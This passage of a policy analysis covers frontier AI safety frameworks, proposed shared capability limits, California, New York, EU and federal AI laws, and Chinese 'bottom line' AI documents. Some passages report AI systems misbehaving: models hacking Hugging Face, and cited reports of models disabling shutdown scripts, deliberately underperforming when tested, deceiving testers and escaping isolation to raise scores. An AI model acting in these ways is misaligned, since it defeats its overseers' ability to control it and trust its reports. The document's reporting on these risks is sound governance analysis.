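A policy can also score well for structure and still commit the company to little. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, praised the framework's clearer thinking about how tests and safeguards fit together. But the commentary objected that the sections on safeguards did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that they worked, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The same objection applies to any policy that relies on words like "sufficiently" and "significantly", including Anthropic's.

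### Clauses about competitors

A company that holds back alone may lose ground to a rival with worse safeguards, and several frameworks now allow for this. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* presented the clause as a sign of competitive pressure. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

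Anthropic had a similar clause. Its main promise, as worded in May 2025, was "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This pledge to pause was never fully unconditional, because a footnote allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic reasoned that it would then be adding little to the total risk.

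On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and removed a pledge to pause. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes the pledge as a promise to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic argues that pausing alone would let less careful rivals take the lead, and that the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said at the time that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training alone (Fortune, 2026).

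Anthropic replaced the pledge with three conditional commitments, which apply mainly to models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If all the competitors with such models can show that they have contained the risk, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay until it can.
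- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay.

Anthropic's policy requires no delay when a competitor is close behind and has poor safeguards, which is the case that originally worried the company. Anthropic may then go ahead on the argument that its own models add little to a risk that others are already imposing, though the board and the trust must both approve if that argument plays a major role. The company must also publish its reasoning, including a comparison with competitors and an account of what it has done to press for regulation. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause in any circumstances.

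Anthropic now also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the dangers. Another new duty is to maintain a roadmap of safety goals and grade itself on them. Anthropic describes these as public goals rather than hard commitments.

Fortune judged that the rewrite left Anthropic significantly less constrained by its own rules. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went further in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that the company had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. In Anthropic's favour, it is more candid in the new text about what it would do under pressure, and a pledge that it expected to abandon would have been worth little. But Anthropic also writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the pledge before any competitor had forced the choice.

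### The argument over substitution

The first argument for relying on company policies is that developers see their models months before anyone else does. Even they have found thresholds hard to define. The February 2026 wording of Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research could have meant that AI doubled the rate of progress, or only that it doubled researchers' productivity, and the company had to clarify in April that it meant progress. In July it revised the threshold again to address a case in which AI tools sped up research dramatically but other sources of progress declined, so the overall pace stayed the same. Anthropic decided that this would not count as crossing the threshold, and acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A treaty that had adopted the February wording would probably still contain it, because treaties are harder to revise than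 company policies.

Companies also move faster than legislatures. Google DeepMind lists four versions of its framework between May 2024 and April 2026. Anthropic published its first policy two years before California passed a law on the subject, so lawmakers had an example to draw on when they began drafting. GovAI says the frameworks served as a foundation for frontier AI rules in California, New York and the European Union. On this view, company policies are a step toward regulation, and their flaws are an unavoidable part of finding out what works.

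In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes an incentive he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits tell other companies that they chose Anthropic because of a safety practice, those companies become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this happens but doubts it is enough. He argues that Anthropic has to stay near the front to influence others, which speeds up the whole field, and he regards even Anthropic's standards as badly inadequate.

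The main objection to these policies is that companies write the rules meant to restrain them. In a review of its first year under its policy, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline and had left some basic techniques out of its tests. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and in the next version of the policy it extended the interval to six months. A regulated company would not normally be able to double a deadline it had missed, although the three-day delay hardly matters and Anthropic disclosed it itself.

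Outside checks remain limited. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a review of whether it followed its own procedures, but the review does not cover whether the outcomes were safe. Anthropic must obtain an external review of a Risk Report only if the trust requests one, or if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information. The reviewers publish an opinion but cannot block a model. Anthropic calls external review an experiment because no well-established organisations exist to carry it out.

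Company policies also do little to restrain governments. Anthropic's recommendations mention states as potential attackers. At the highest threshold, a developer should be able to show that even users backed by "top-tier states" will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. That protects a model from a foreign intelligence service, but it does not stop a government from training its own model for a weapons programme or asking a company for special access to one. Only states can promise one another not to do these things, and company frameworks cannot replace that promise. The policies also cannot bind a developer that has never published one.

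The developers do not claim that their policies are sufficient. Anthropic writes that the best way to implement its recommendations is probably "governance of all relevant frontier AI developers by third parties", who would decide which companies must make a case for safety and whether that case is adequate. It also wants countries to harmonise their standards to avoid a race to the bottom. OpenAI wrote in a policy statement that "technical work inside individual labs will not be enough" and called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September 2026, set out complementary national and international standards, common measurements and shared procedures for reporting incidents.

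Companies may ask for regulation partly to shape it or to burden smaller competitors, but their requests still undercut the idea that company policies can replace government rules. Developers' expertise is a good reason to involve them in drafting thresholds, but a much weaker reason to let them decide when they have crossed one.

### The offers of November and December 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei and the leaders of OpenAI each published a proposal for slowing down. Amodei's essay was a sequel to one from September that had called for a slowdown in AI development (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). In the new essay, he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. According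 to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. No incident had prompted the delay.

Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and said that it would wait 14 days before using each new model for research on AI capabilities. These delays put Anthropic at a disadvantage because, by Amodei's account, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic adopted both measures voluntarily and could reverse them at its own discretion.

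Amodei therefore coupled the delay with a call for a law requiring risk assessments, testing, auditing, and evaluators who work inside companies with employee-like access. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors without human involvement, and would provide for pacing frontier AI development as a whole. Amodei wants federal law to set mainly a minimum standard that states can exceed, and he would not let compliance shield companies from liability. He still considers a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

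Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomed the essay as a step in the right direction but found it far too small. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the six-week delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. They think making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. Because the American lead over China is much shorter than that, they conclude that international coordination is probably necessary. They would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate a deal.

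In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of the company's founders, argued for a series of limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". They added that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. As Constantin (2026) explained in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, developers would agree on a limit and would have to show adequate safeguards before moving past it to the next. Each limit would therefore be a threshold, but a new kind because several companies would share it.

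A shared limit needs a shared measure, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested one earlier in November. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of *N* tokens (words or parts of words), the model gives each token *x*ᵢ a probability *p*(*x*ᵢ) based on the tokens before it. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*(*x*ᵢ)

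The perplexity is *e* raised to the power *L*. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

The measure is attractive because it gives a number, whereas existing frameworks rely on judgements about "significant" help. It also captures gains that a compute threshold misses. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a METR researcher who thought perplexity a much better guide than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures going back to GPT-3.5, although they gave competitors a clearer view of the company's position. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project commented that this was more than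 Anthropic had done.

Anthropic followed on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published the company's own loss curve. Kaplan offered to collaborate on shared measures but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss. Loss misses much of what makes a model capable, because it does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code, solve scientific problems and behave as assistants. Developers could also easily game the measure, and a cap on loss would push them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which the cap would not restrict.

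*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives an idea of how much progress a cap on perplexity would miss. Vladimir Ivanov and his co-authors compared open-weight reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download, using an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. The researchers are not sure it would, especially once a cap had made reinforcement learning the main route to better models.

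Kaplan treats these drawbacks as problems that a complete pacing system would have to mitigate, so the two companies disagree more about the measure than about the aim. Their proposals do not specify who would verify the figures or what would happen to a company that crossed a limit. Chinese developers would also have to take part for a common limit to hold for long, since by Amodei's estimate American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of them.

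## Laws that turn company thresholds into legal duties

OpenAI and Anthropic proposed shared limits in November 2026 without specifying who would enforce them. By then, California could fine large developers for breaking their own safety frameworks, New York was about to follow, and EU regulators had gained the power to inspect models and take them off the market. Developers in all three places still choose their own thresholds, and none of these laws bans a frontier model for having a particular capability.

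### California's Senate Bill 53

The California Assembly passed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) by 59 votes to 7 in September 2025 and the Senate by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September, and it took effect in January 2026.

SB 53, archived in AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to any "frontier developer" that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the threshold is ten times the EU's. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Only large developers must write a framework, and only they face the law's fines. A well-funded start-up with no revenue could therefore train a frontier model without publishing any thresholds. Lawmakers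 raised the revenue test from the original $100 million late in the process, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of the following:

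- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

This list overlaps with much of the Beijing scientists' red lines, but California's SB 53 uses it to define what companies must assess. The definition excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. A company therefore cannot argue that a rival's model already gives the same help, an argument Meta's framework allowed. The definition also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", so the law does not restrict such use of a model.

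A large developer's framework must cover ten topics, including the company's thresholds for identifying dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased weights, and the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. The company only has to describe how it "approaches" each topic, and the law sets no minimum standard. But once the company publishes its framework, it must comply with it. If it doesn't, California's attorney general can take it to court, whereas the Seoul commitments have no such enforcement.

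A large developer must also publish a report before or when it releases a new model, summarising its risk assessments, their results and outsiders' involvement. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use of its models. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that could be fined.

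A law that enforces a company's own promises gives the company a reason to promise less. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. A company can also change the framework that SB 53 requires at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

### New York's RAISE Act, before and after amendment

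The New York legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, would have barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused through a weapon of mass destruction or through criminal conduct by a model acting on its own. The attorney general could have sought an injunction and fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations.

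This ban came closer to a red line than anything in SB 53, although judges would have had wide discretion over what counted as "unreasonable". A company could not have made a dangerous release lawful by rewriting its own policy. The ban also covered most use of a model by its own developer, except for training and evaluation. Because the bill defined large developers by their spending on computing power, it could have applied to a company with no revenue.

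In December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing New York's RAISE Act with wording taken directly from SB 53, according to Transformer's *We’re in the dumbest timeline*. Technology companies had pressed for changes, while the bill's sponsors wanted stronger guardrails, according to Andrews in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Hochul signed the act on 19 December after negotiating an amendment with lawmakers, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

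The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases and the provision for injunctions. It adopted California's compute and revenue tests and California's definition of catastrophic risk. It also lowered the maximum fine to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York is still stricter than California in some respects. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and send summaries of internal risks every three months unless the state agrees to a less frequent schedule.

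New York also forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts. A company can meet this rule without showing that its models are safe. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026 (Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026), and developers have until 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect, to register. On 17 November the attorney general announced a unit to enforce it (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Governor Hochul has said the state could also require an AI "kill switch" (Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov.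 Hochul announces*, 2026). That might take new legislation, because the amended act lets the regulator implement existing duties and add reporting requirements but does not mention technical safeguards. Illinois passed its own frontier AI law in 2026, which takes effect in 2027. Global Relay's *Illinois imposes transparency and safety standards on frontier AI* (2026) called it the strongest such framework in the country.

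California and New York both define a critical safety incident narrowly. In most cases, someone must already have died or been injured, or a catastrophic risk must have caused harm. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's models hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 with no known injuries, so California's reporting duty probably applied only if the models had also deceived OpenAI in this way. New York's RAISE Act, as first passed, had a wider definition that included a model acting without a user's request, if the episode gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

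### The EU Code of Practice

For general-purpose models above its compute threshold, the EU's AI Act relies mainly on duties to assess and reduce "systemic risks", not on outright bans like those it places on some uses of AI. Companies can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter turns the method of company frameworks into a procedure under a regulator's supervision:

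1. The company identifies its model's systemic risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
2. For each risk, it normally defines measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached.
3. It states which level of risk it will accept and why, and leaves a safety margin.
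4. It goes ahead with development, release or use only if it finds the risks acceptable. If they are not, it must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it.

The company sets both the tiers and the criteria for accepting a risk, much as in the Seoul commitments. Unlike under those commitments, it must submit its framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The framework is due within five business days of its approval, and each report is due by the time the model goes on the market, though in some cases a company may send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. Deadlines for reporting serious incidents range from two days for major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health.

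Roughly two dozen companies were on the Commission's first list of signatories to the Code in August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. None of the large Chinese developers was on the list. The "more than 180 organizations" in Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) signed a different code, on labelling AI-generated content.

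The duties on model providers began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines, as 高 (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The corrective measures can include taking a model off the market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

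The AI Office has few staff to use these powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The office also depends on companies to tell it about incidents. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the Hugging Face hack from a company blog post. The Commission has since opened channels for public complaints, for businesses that build on other companies' models, and for whistleblowers.

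South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is the closest equivalent in Asia. Developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the life of any system that was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations and meets other criteria, and they must report the results to the government. The act sets no capability level at which development or release must stop. Its maximum administrative fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government planned to impose no fines for at least the first year.

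### When a model crosses its maker's threshold

Suppose a company with several billion dollars in revenue tests a new model in March 2027. The model crosses the company's threshold for biological weapons, and the company's published framework rules out release until certain safeguards are in place. The safeguards are not ready, but a competitor is about to launch a similar model.

The company does not have to report the test result to California or New York immediately, since crossing a threshold in a test is not a critical safety incident. If it releases the model without the safeguards, either state's attorney general can sue it for breaking its own framework, but the fine would probably be small compared with the income from an early launch. The company can lawfully avoid this by loosening the framework before it releases the model. It would have to publish the new text and a justification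 within 30 days, and by the time of release it would have to summarise the risk assessment without misleading anyone, so the public would learn what it had done.

The attorney general would have had more power under the RAISE Act as first passed. A company's own finding that it needed more safeguards would have been strong evidence in a request for an injunction, although a crossed threshold would not have proved that the risk was unreasonable.

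In the EU, a company that has signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice may not release a model that fails the company's own acceptance criteria. The company could change those criteria, but would have to justify the change to the AI Office. If the European Commission's evaluation of the model raised serious and substantiated concerns, the Commission could require the company to restrict or withdraw it. The Commission has the same powers over companies that have not signed the Code. Meta, which has not signed, would have to show by other means that it met the AI Act's requirements.

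| Law | Main duties | When | Does it forbid release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Follow the framework; publish a summary of the risk assessment | By the time of release | No, but breaking the framework can cost up to $1 million |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | The same, and keep a disclosure statement on file | Summary by release; statement before developing or operating in the state | Only if the company has not filed the statement |
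| New York, RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | Publish a safety protocol; prevent unreasonable risk | Before release | Yes, if the risk is unreasonable |
| EU AI Act, for signatories of the Code | Judge the risk against the company's own criteria; report to the AI Office | By release, with a short extension in some cases | Yes, if the company finds the risk unacceptable; the Commission can also restrict or withdraw a model |

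### Federal proposals in December 2026

The United States had no comparable federal law in early December 2026. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three serious proposals under consideration by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

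| Proposal | Who tests models | Could the government block a model? | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Independent organisations | Yes, if it is dangerous | Leaves stronger ones in place |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Yes; every advanced model needs approval before release | Leaves stronger ones in place |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Yes, if it is unacceptably dangerous | Leaves stronger ones in place |
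| Anthropic's draft, October version | Independent evaluators, whom developers may pay | Only if it poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Overrides some |

The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the original on 23 July (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It already included a power to suspend a model's development or deployment, but it would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure, according to the newsletter Policy Gradients. Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte had not formally backed it by early December. It is the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

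Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system that requires developers to get permission before releasing an advanced model. Under SB 53, a developer can release a model without that permission but risks a fine afterward.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would test models both before companies used them internally and before release, and models would have to meet government standards. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could also require companies to observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to maintain meaningful human oversight. The Center could, in effect, ban fully automated AI research. Such a ban would be a government limit on how a capability is used in development, which is closer to the red lines that campaigners want than anything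 in the state laws.

The SAFE AI Act's sponsors are Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office, Jacobs says the bill would mean that "Americans’ safety never depends on a company’s promise". The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to come into force. Hashim thinks that is far too long at the current pace of AI progress. All three proposals will lapse when the current Congress ends, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them after the new Congress convenes in January 2027, with Democrats in control.

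Anthropic's draft would give the government much less power to intervene. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Evaluators would report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment.

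The word "imminent" would matter for the biological weapons threshold. A model that could help a novice make a weapon is dangerous, but the danger may not be imminent until somebody tries to use it that way. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic first defended the proposals as "sensible policies", then said it would revise the wording on state laws.

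### National law as groundwork or as a substitute

These laws could make a treaty easier to reach. Governments usually find it easier to accept an international duty that their own law already imposes, and they need domestic regulators to carry it out. A shared model is also emerging. New York copied California's definitions almost word for word, and Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states and an influence "beyond our borders", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds an emerging consensus on making companies adopt and publish safety frameworks, even as international meetings have turned away from safety. SB 53 also leaves room for wider alignment, because from January 2027 a state agency must review the law's definitions each year and take thresholds in international standards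 into account.

But these jurisdictions mostly share disclosure rules. A treaty that copied SB 53 would require countries to make companies publish their thresholds and report accidents. This would give governments common information and perhaps a basis for checking one another's companies, but the treaty would contain no red lines. New York could have banned dangerous releases but chose to align with California instead. The EU's power to withdraw models and the federal proposals to block them are a better basis for a prohibition, because a government that can stop a model at home can credibly promise other governments that it will.

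One argument against the need for a treaty is that national laws already reach across borders. The EU's rules cover foreign companies that offer models there, and New York's cover any frontier model deployed in the state. A developer serving both markets has to comply with both sets of rules and may find it simplest to apply the stricter rules everywhere. National laws are also quicker to pass and amend than treaties. California enacted SB 53 less than nine months after its introduction, while the promised international thresholds never appeared.

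These laws work best for risks that come with selling a model. They do little about a model that a foreign company develops and uses only at home, and SB 53 exempts lawful federal activity. A national law also cannot assure a country that its rivals will accept the same limits. Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause because it lacked that assurance about its competitors, and Congress would face the same problem if it capped how fast American models could improve. The stricter a national law is, the more its supporters will need other countries to match it, so a law like the SAFE AI Act would probably strengthen the case for an agreement with China. Disclosure laws like SB 53 cost companies much less and create less pressure for other countries to match them, so governments can more easily stop at disclosure.

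## China's official use of "red line" and "bottom line"

The United States could limit its own frontier developers more easily if China accepted similar limits. Chinese officials have called for AI to stay under human control since 2023, and by September 2026 their main safety document described models that refuse to shut down. They usually call this limit a "bottom line" (*dixian*, 底线). "Red line" (*hongxian*, 红线) is often the stronger term in Chinese politics because it tends to come with a number or a map, and with an official who is held accountable if anyone crosses it.

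### What the terms mean at home

China's best-known red line protects farmland. Since 2006, national plans have required the country to keep at least 1.8 billion mu (about 120 million hectares) of it. The central government divides the total among the provinces, whose leaders sign commitments to protect their share. Under a 2022 policy, leaders who miss the target fail their whole performance review and remain answerable for life.

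The Environmental Protection Law, as revised in 2014, requires the state to draw ecological red lines (生态保护红线) around important and fragile areas. These lines now enclose more than 30% of China's land. In practice, both ecological and farmland red lines are closer to strictly enforced quotas than to absolute bans. A local government may build on farmland if an equal area elsewhere comes into cultivation, and the state allows limited activities inside the ecological lines, including some national infrastructure.

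Chinese diplomats use "red line" for political boundaries. In November 2024 Xi Jinping told Joe Biden that China had four red lines: Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's path and political system, and its right to development. The fourth is relevant to AI because Chinese officials regard American export controls on chips as an attack on that right.

A bottom line is a minimum that an official must maintain. "Bottom-line thinking" (底线思维), which Xi has urged on officials since his first years in power, means preparing for the worst case while working for the best. It commits officials to foreseeing dangers and preventing the worst, but it usually sets no numerical limit and leaves the means open. A bottom line can also mark a political boundary. In 2013 the internet regulator, which now also oversees AI, had well-known bloggers accept "seven bottom lines" (七条底线) for online speech, including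 the socialist system, the national interest and public order.

### The AI documents in order

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and later documents build on it. Its firmest language concerns sovereignty. China "opposes" (反对) both the use of AI to interfere in other countries' internal affairs and exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI. On the technology, the initiative calls for testing, risk grading and human control. The Shanghai Declaration, issued at the World AI Conference in July 2024, is milder still and calls for controllability alongside fairness.

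TC260, a standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, wrote the AI Safety Governance Framework. The first version, released on 9 September 2024, was written "to implement" the 2023 initiative, according to the English text in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024). China Media Project (2024) noted that the framework's list of risks included AI trying to seize control from humans. In that scenario, a future system might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power. The framework said only that this "could not be ruled out", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

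TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* also contains the phrase 严守安全底线, "strictly hold the bottom line of safety". The English text translates it as "We make every effort to ensure AI safety", which leaves out the bottom line. This translation is weak but defensible, since holding a bottom line does take effort. *Anquan* (安全) also means both "safety" and "security", so the phrase can refer to a model that misbehaves or to a threat to the state.

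The Global AI Governance Action Plan followed at the World AI Conference in July 2025. It proposed a system for testing and grading risks, and ways to share information about threats. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* found the plan's safety proposals detailed but their implementation unclear.

Version 2.0 of the framework, from September 2025, went further on loss of control. It describes a scenario in which AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, then acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. The committee also added preventing loss of control to its governing principles. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose own framework has "red lines" that serve as thresholds, explained the change in a commentary on the regulator's website. According to China Daily, he wrote that the bottom line covers humanity's long-term survival as well as national security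 and social stability. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, saw growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models, but thought the countermeasures weak.

| Document | Phrase on limits | What it marks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下 ("ensure that AI always remains under human control") | General caution; a political boundary where it deals with sovereignty | Diplomatic text |
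| Shanghai Declaration, July 2024 | 安全性、可靠性、可控性和公平性 ("safety, reliability, controllability and fairness") | General caution | Diplomatic text |
| Framework 1.0, September 2024 | 严守安全底线 ("strictly hold the bottom line of safety") | Caution about harm to the state, the public and individuals | Guidance |
| Action Plan, July 2025 | 分类分级管理 ("management by category and level") | General caution, with a method | Diplomatic text |
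| Framework 2.0, September 2025 | 可信应用、防范失控 ("trusted application, preventing loss of control") | Caution about human survival; a political boundary in Wang's reading | Guidance |
| Framework 3.0, September 2026 | 筑牢安全底线 ("build a solid bottom line of safety") | Caution, with human control as the stated aim | Guidance |

### Version 3.0 on loss of control

The committee released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework's five governing principles use "bottom line" twice but never "red line".

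TC260 writes in the preface to its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) that AI already shows a "self-accelerating trend" (自加速态势), in which models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. It calls for "attention and vigilance" (关注和警惕) over whether the speed and direction of progress will outrun human foresight and control. The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 had wanted to go further and forbid AI from improving itself without human approval.

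The list of risks is more concrete than in earlier versions. It includes models breaking rules to complete a task, obtaining system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceiving their testers and refusing users' instructions. The committee cites industry reports of models that disabled their shutdown script, and of others that deliberately did worse when they noticed they were being tested. Some reportedly broke out of isolation and intruded into real systems to improve their test scores. This appears to refer to OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, although the passage names neither. These risks, together with the framework's warnings about self-improvement and autonomous cyberattacks, cover at least four of the five dangers on the Beijing scientists' list.

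It treats them as risks to manage. The first principle is to hold the bottom line of safety and "take timely measures" (及时采取措施) against risks to the public's rights, the public interest, national security, and human survival and development. This calls for action but does not specify which models to stop. The fifth principle repeats the 2023 initiative's words about keeping AI under human control. Read strictly, those words would forbid any system that humans could not control, but the principle gives no test for loss of control. It calls for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

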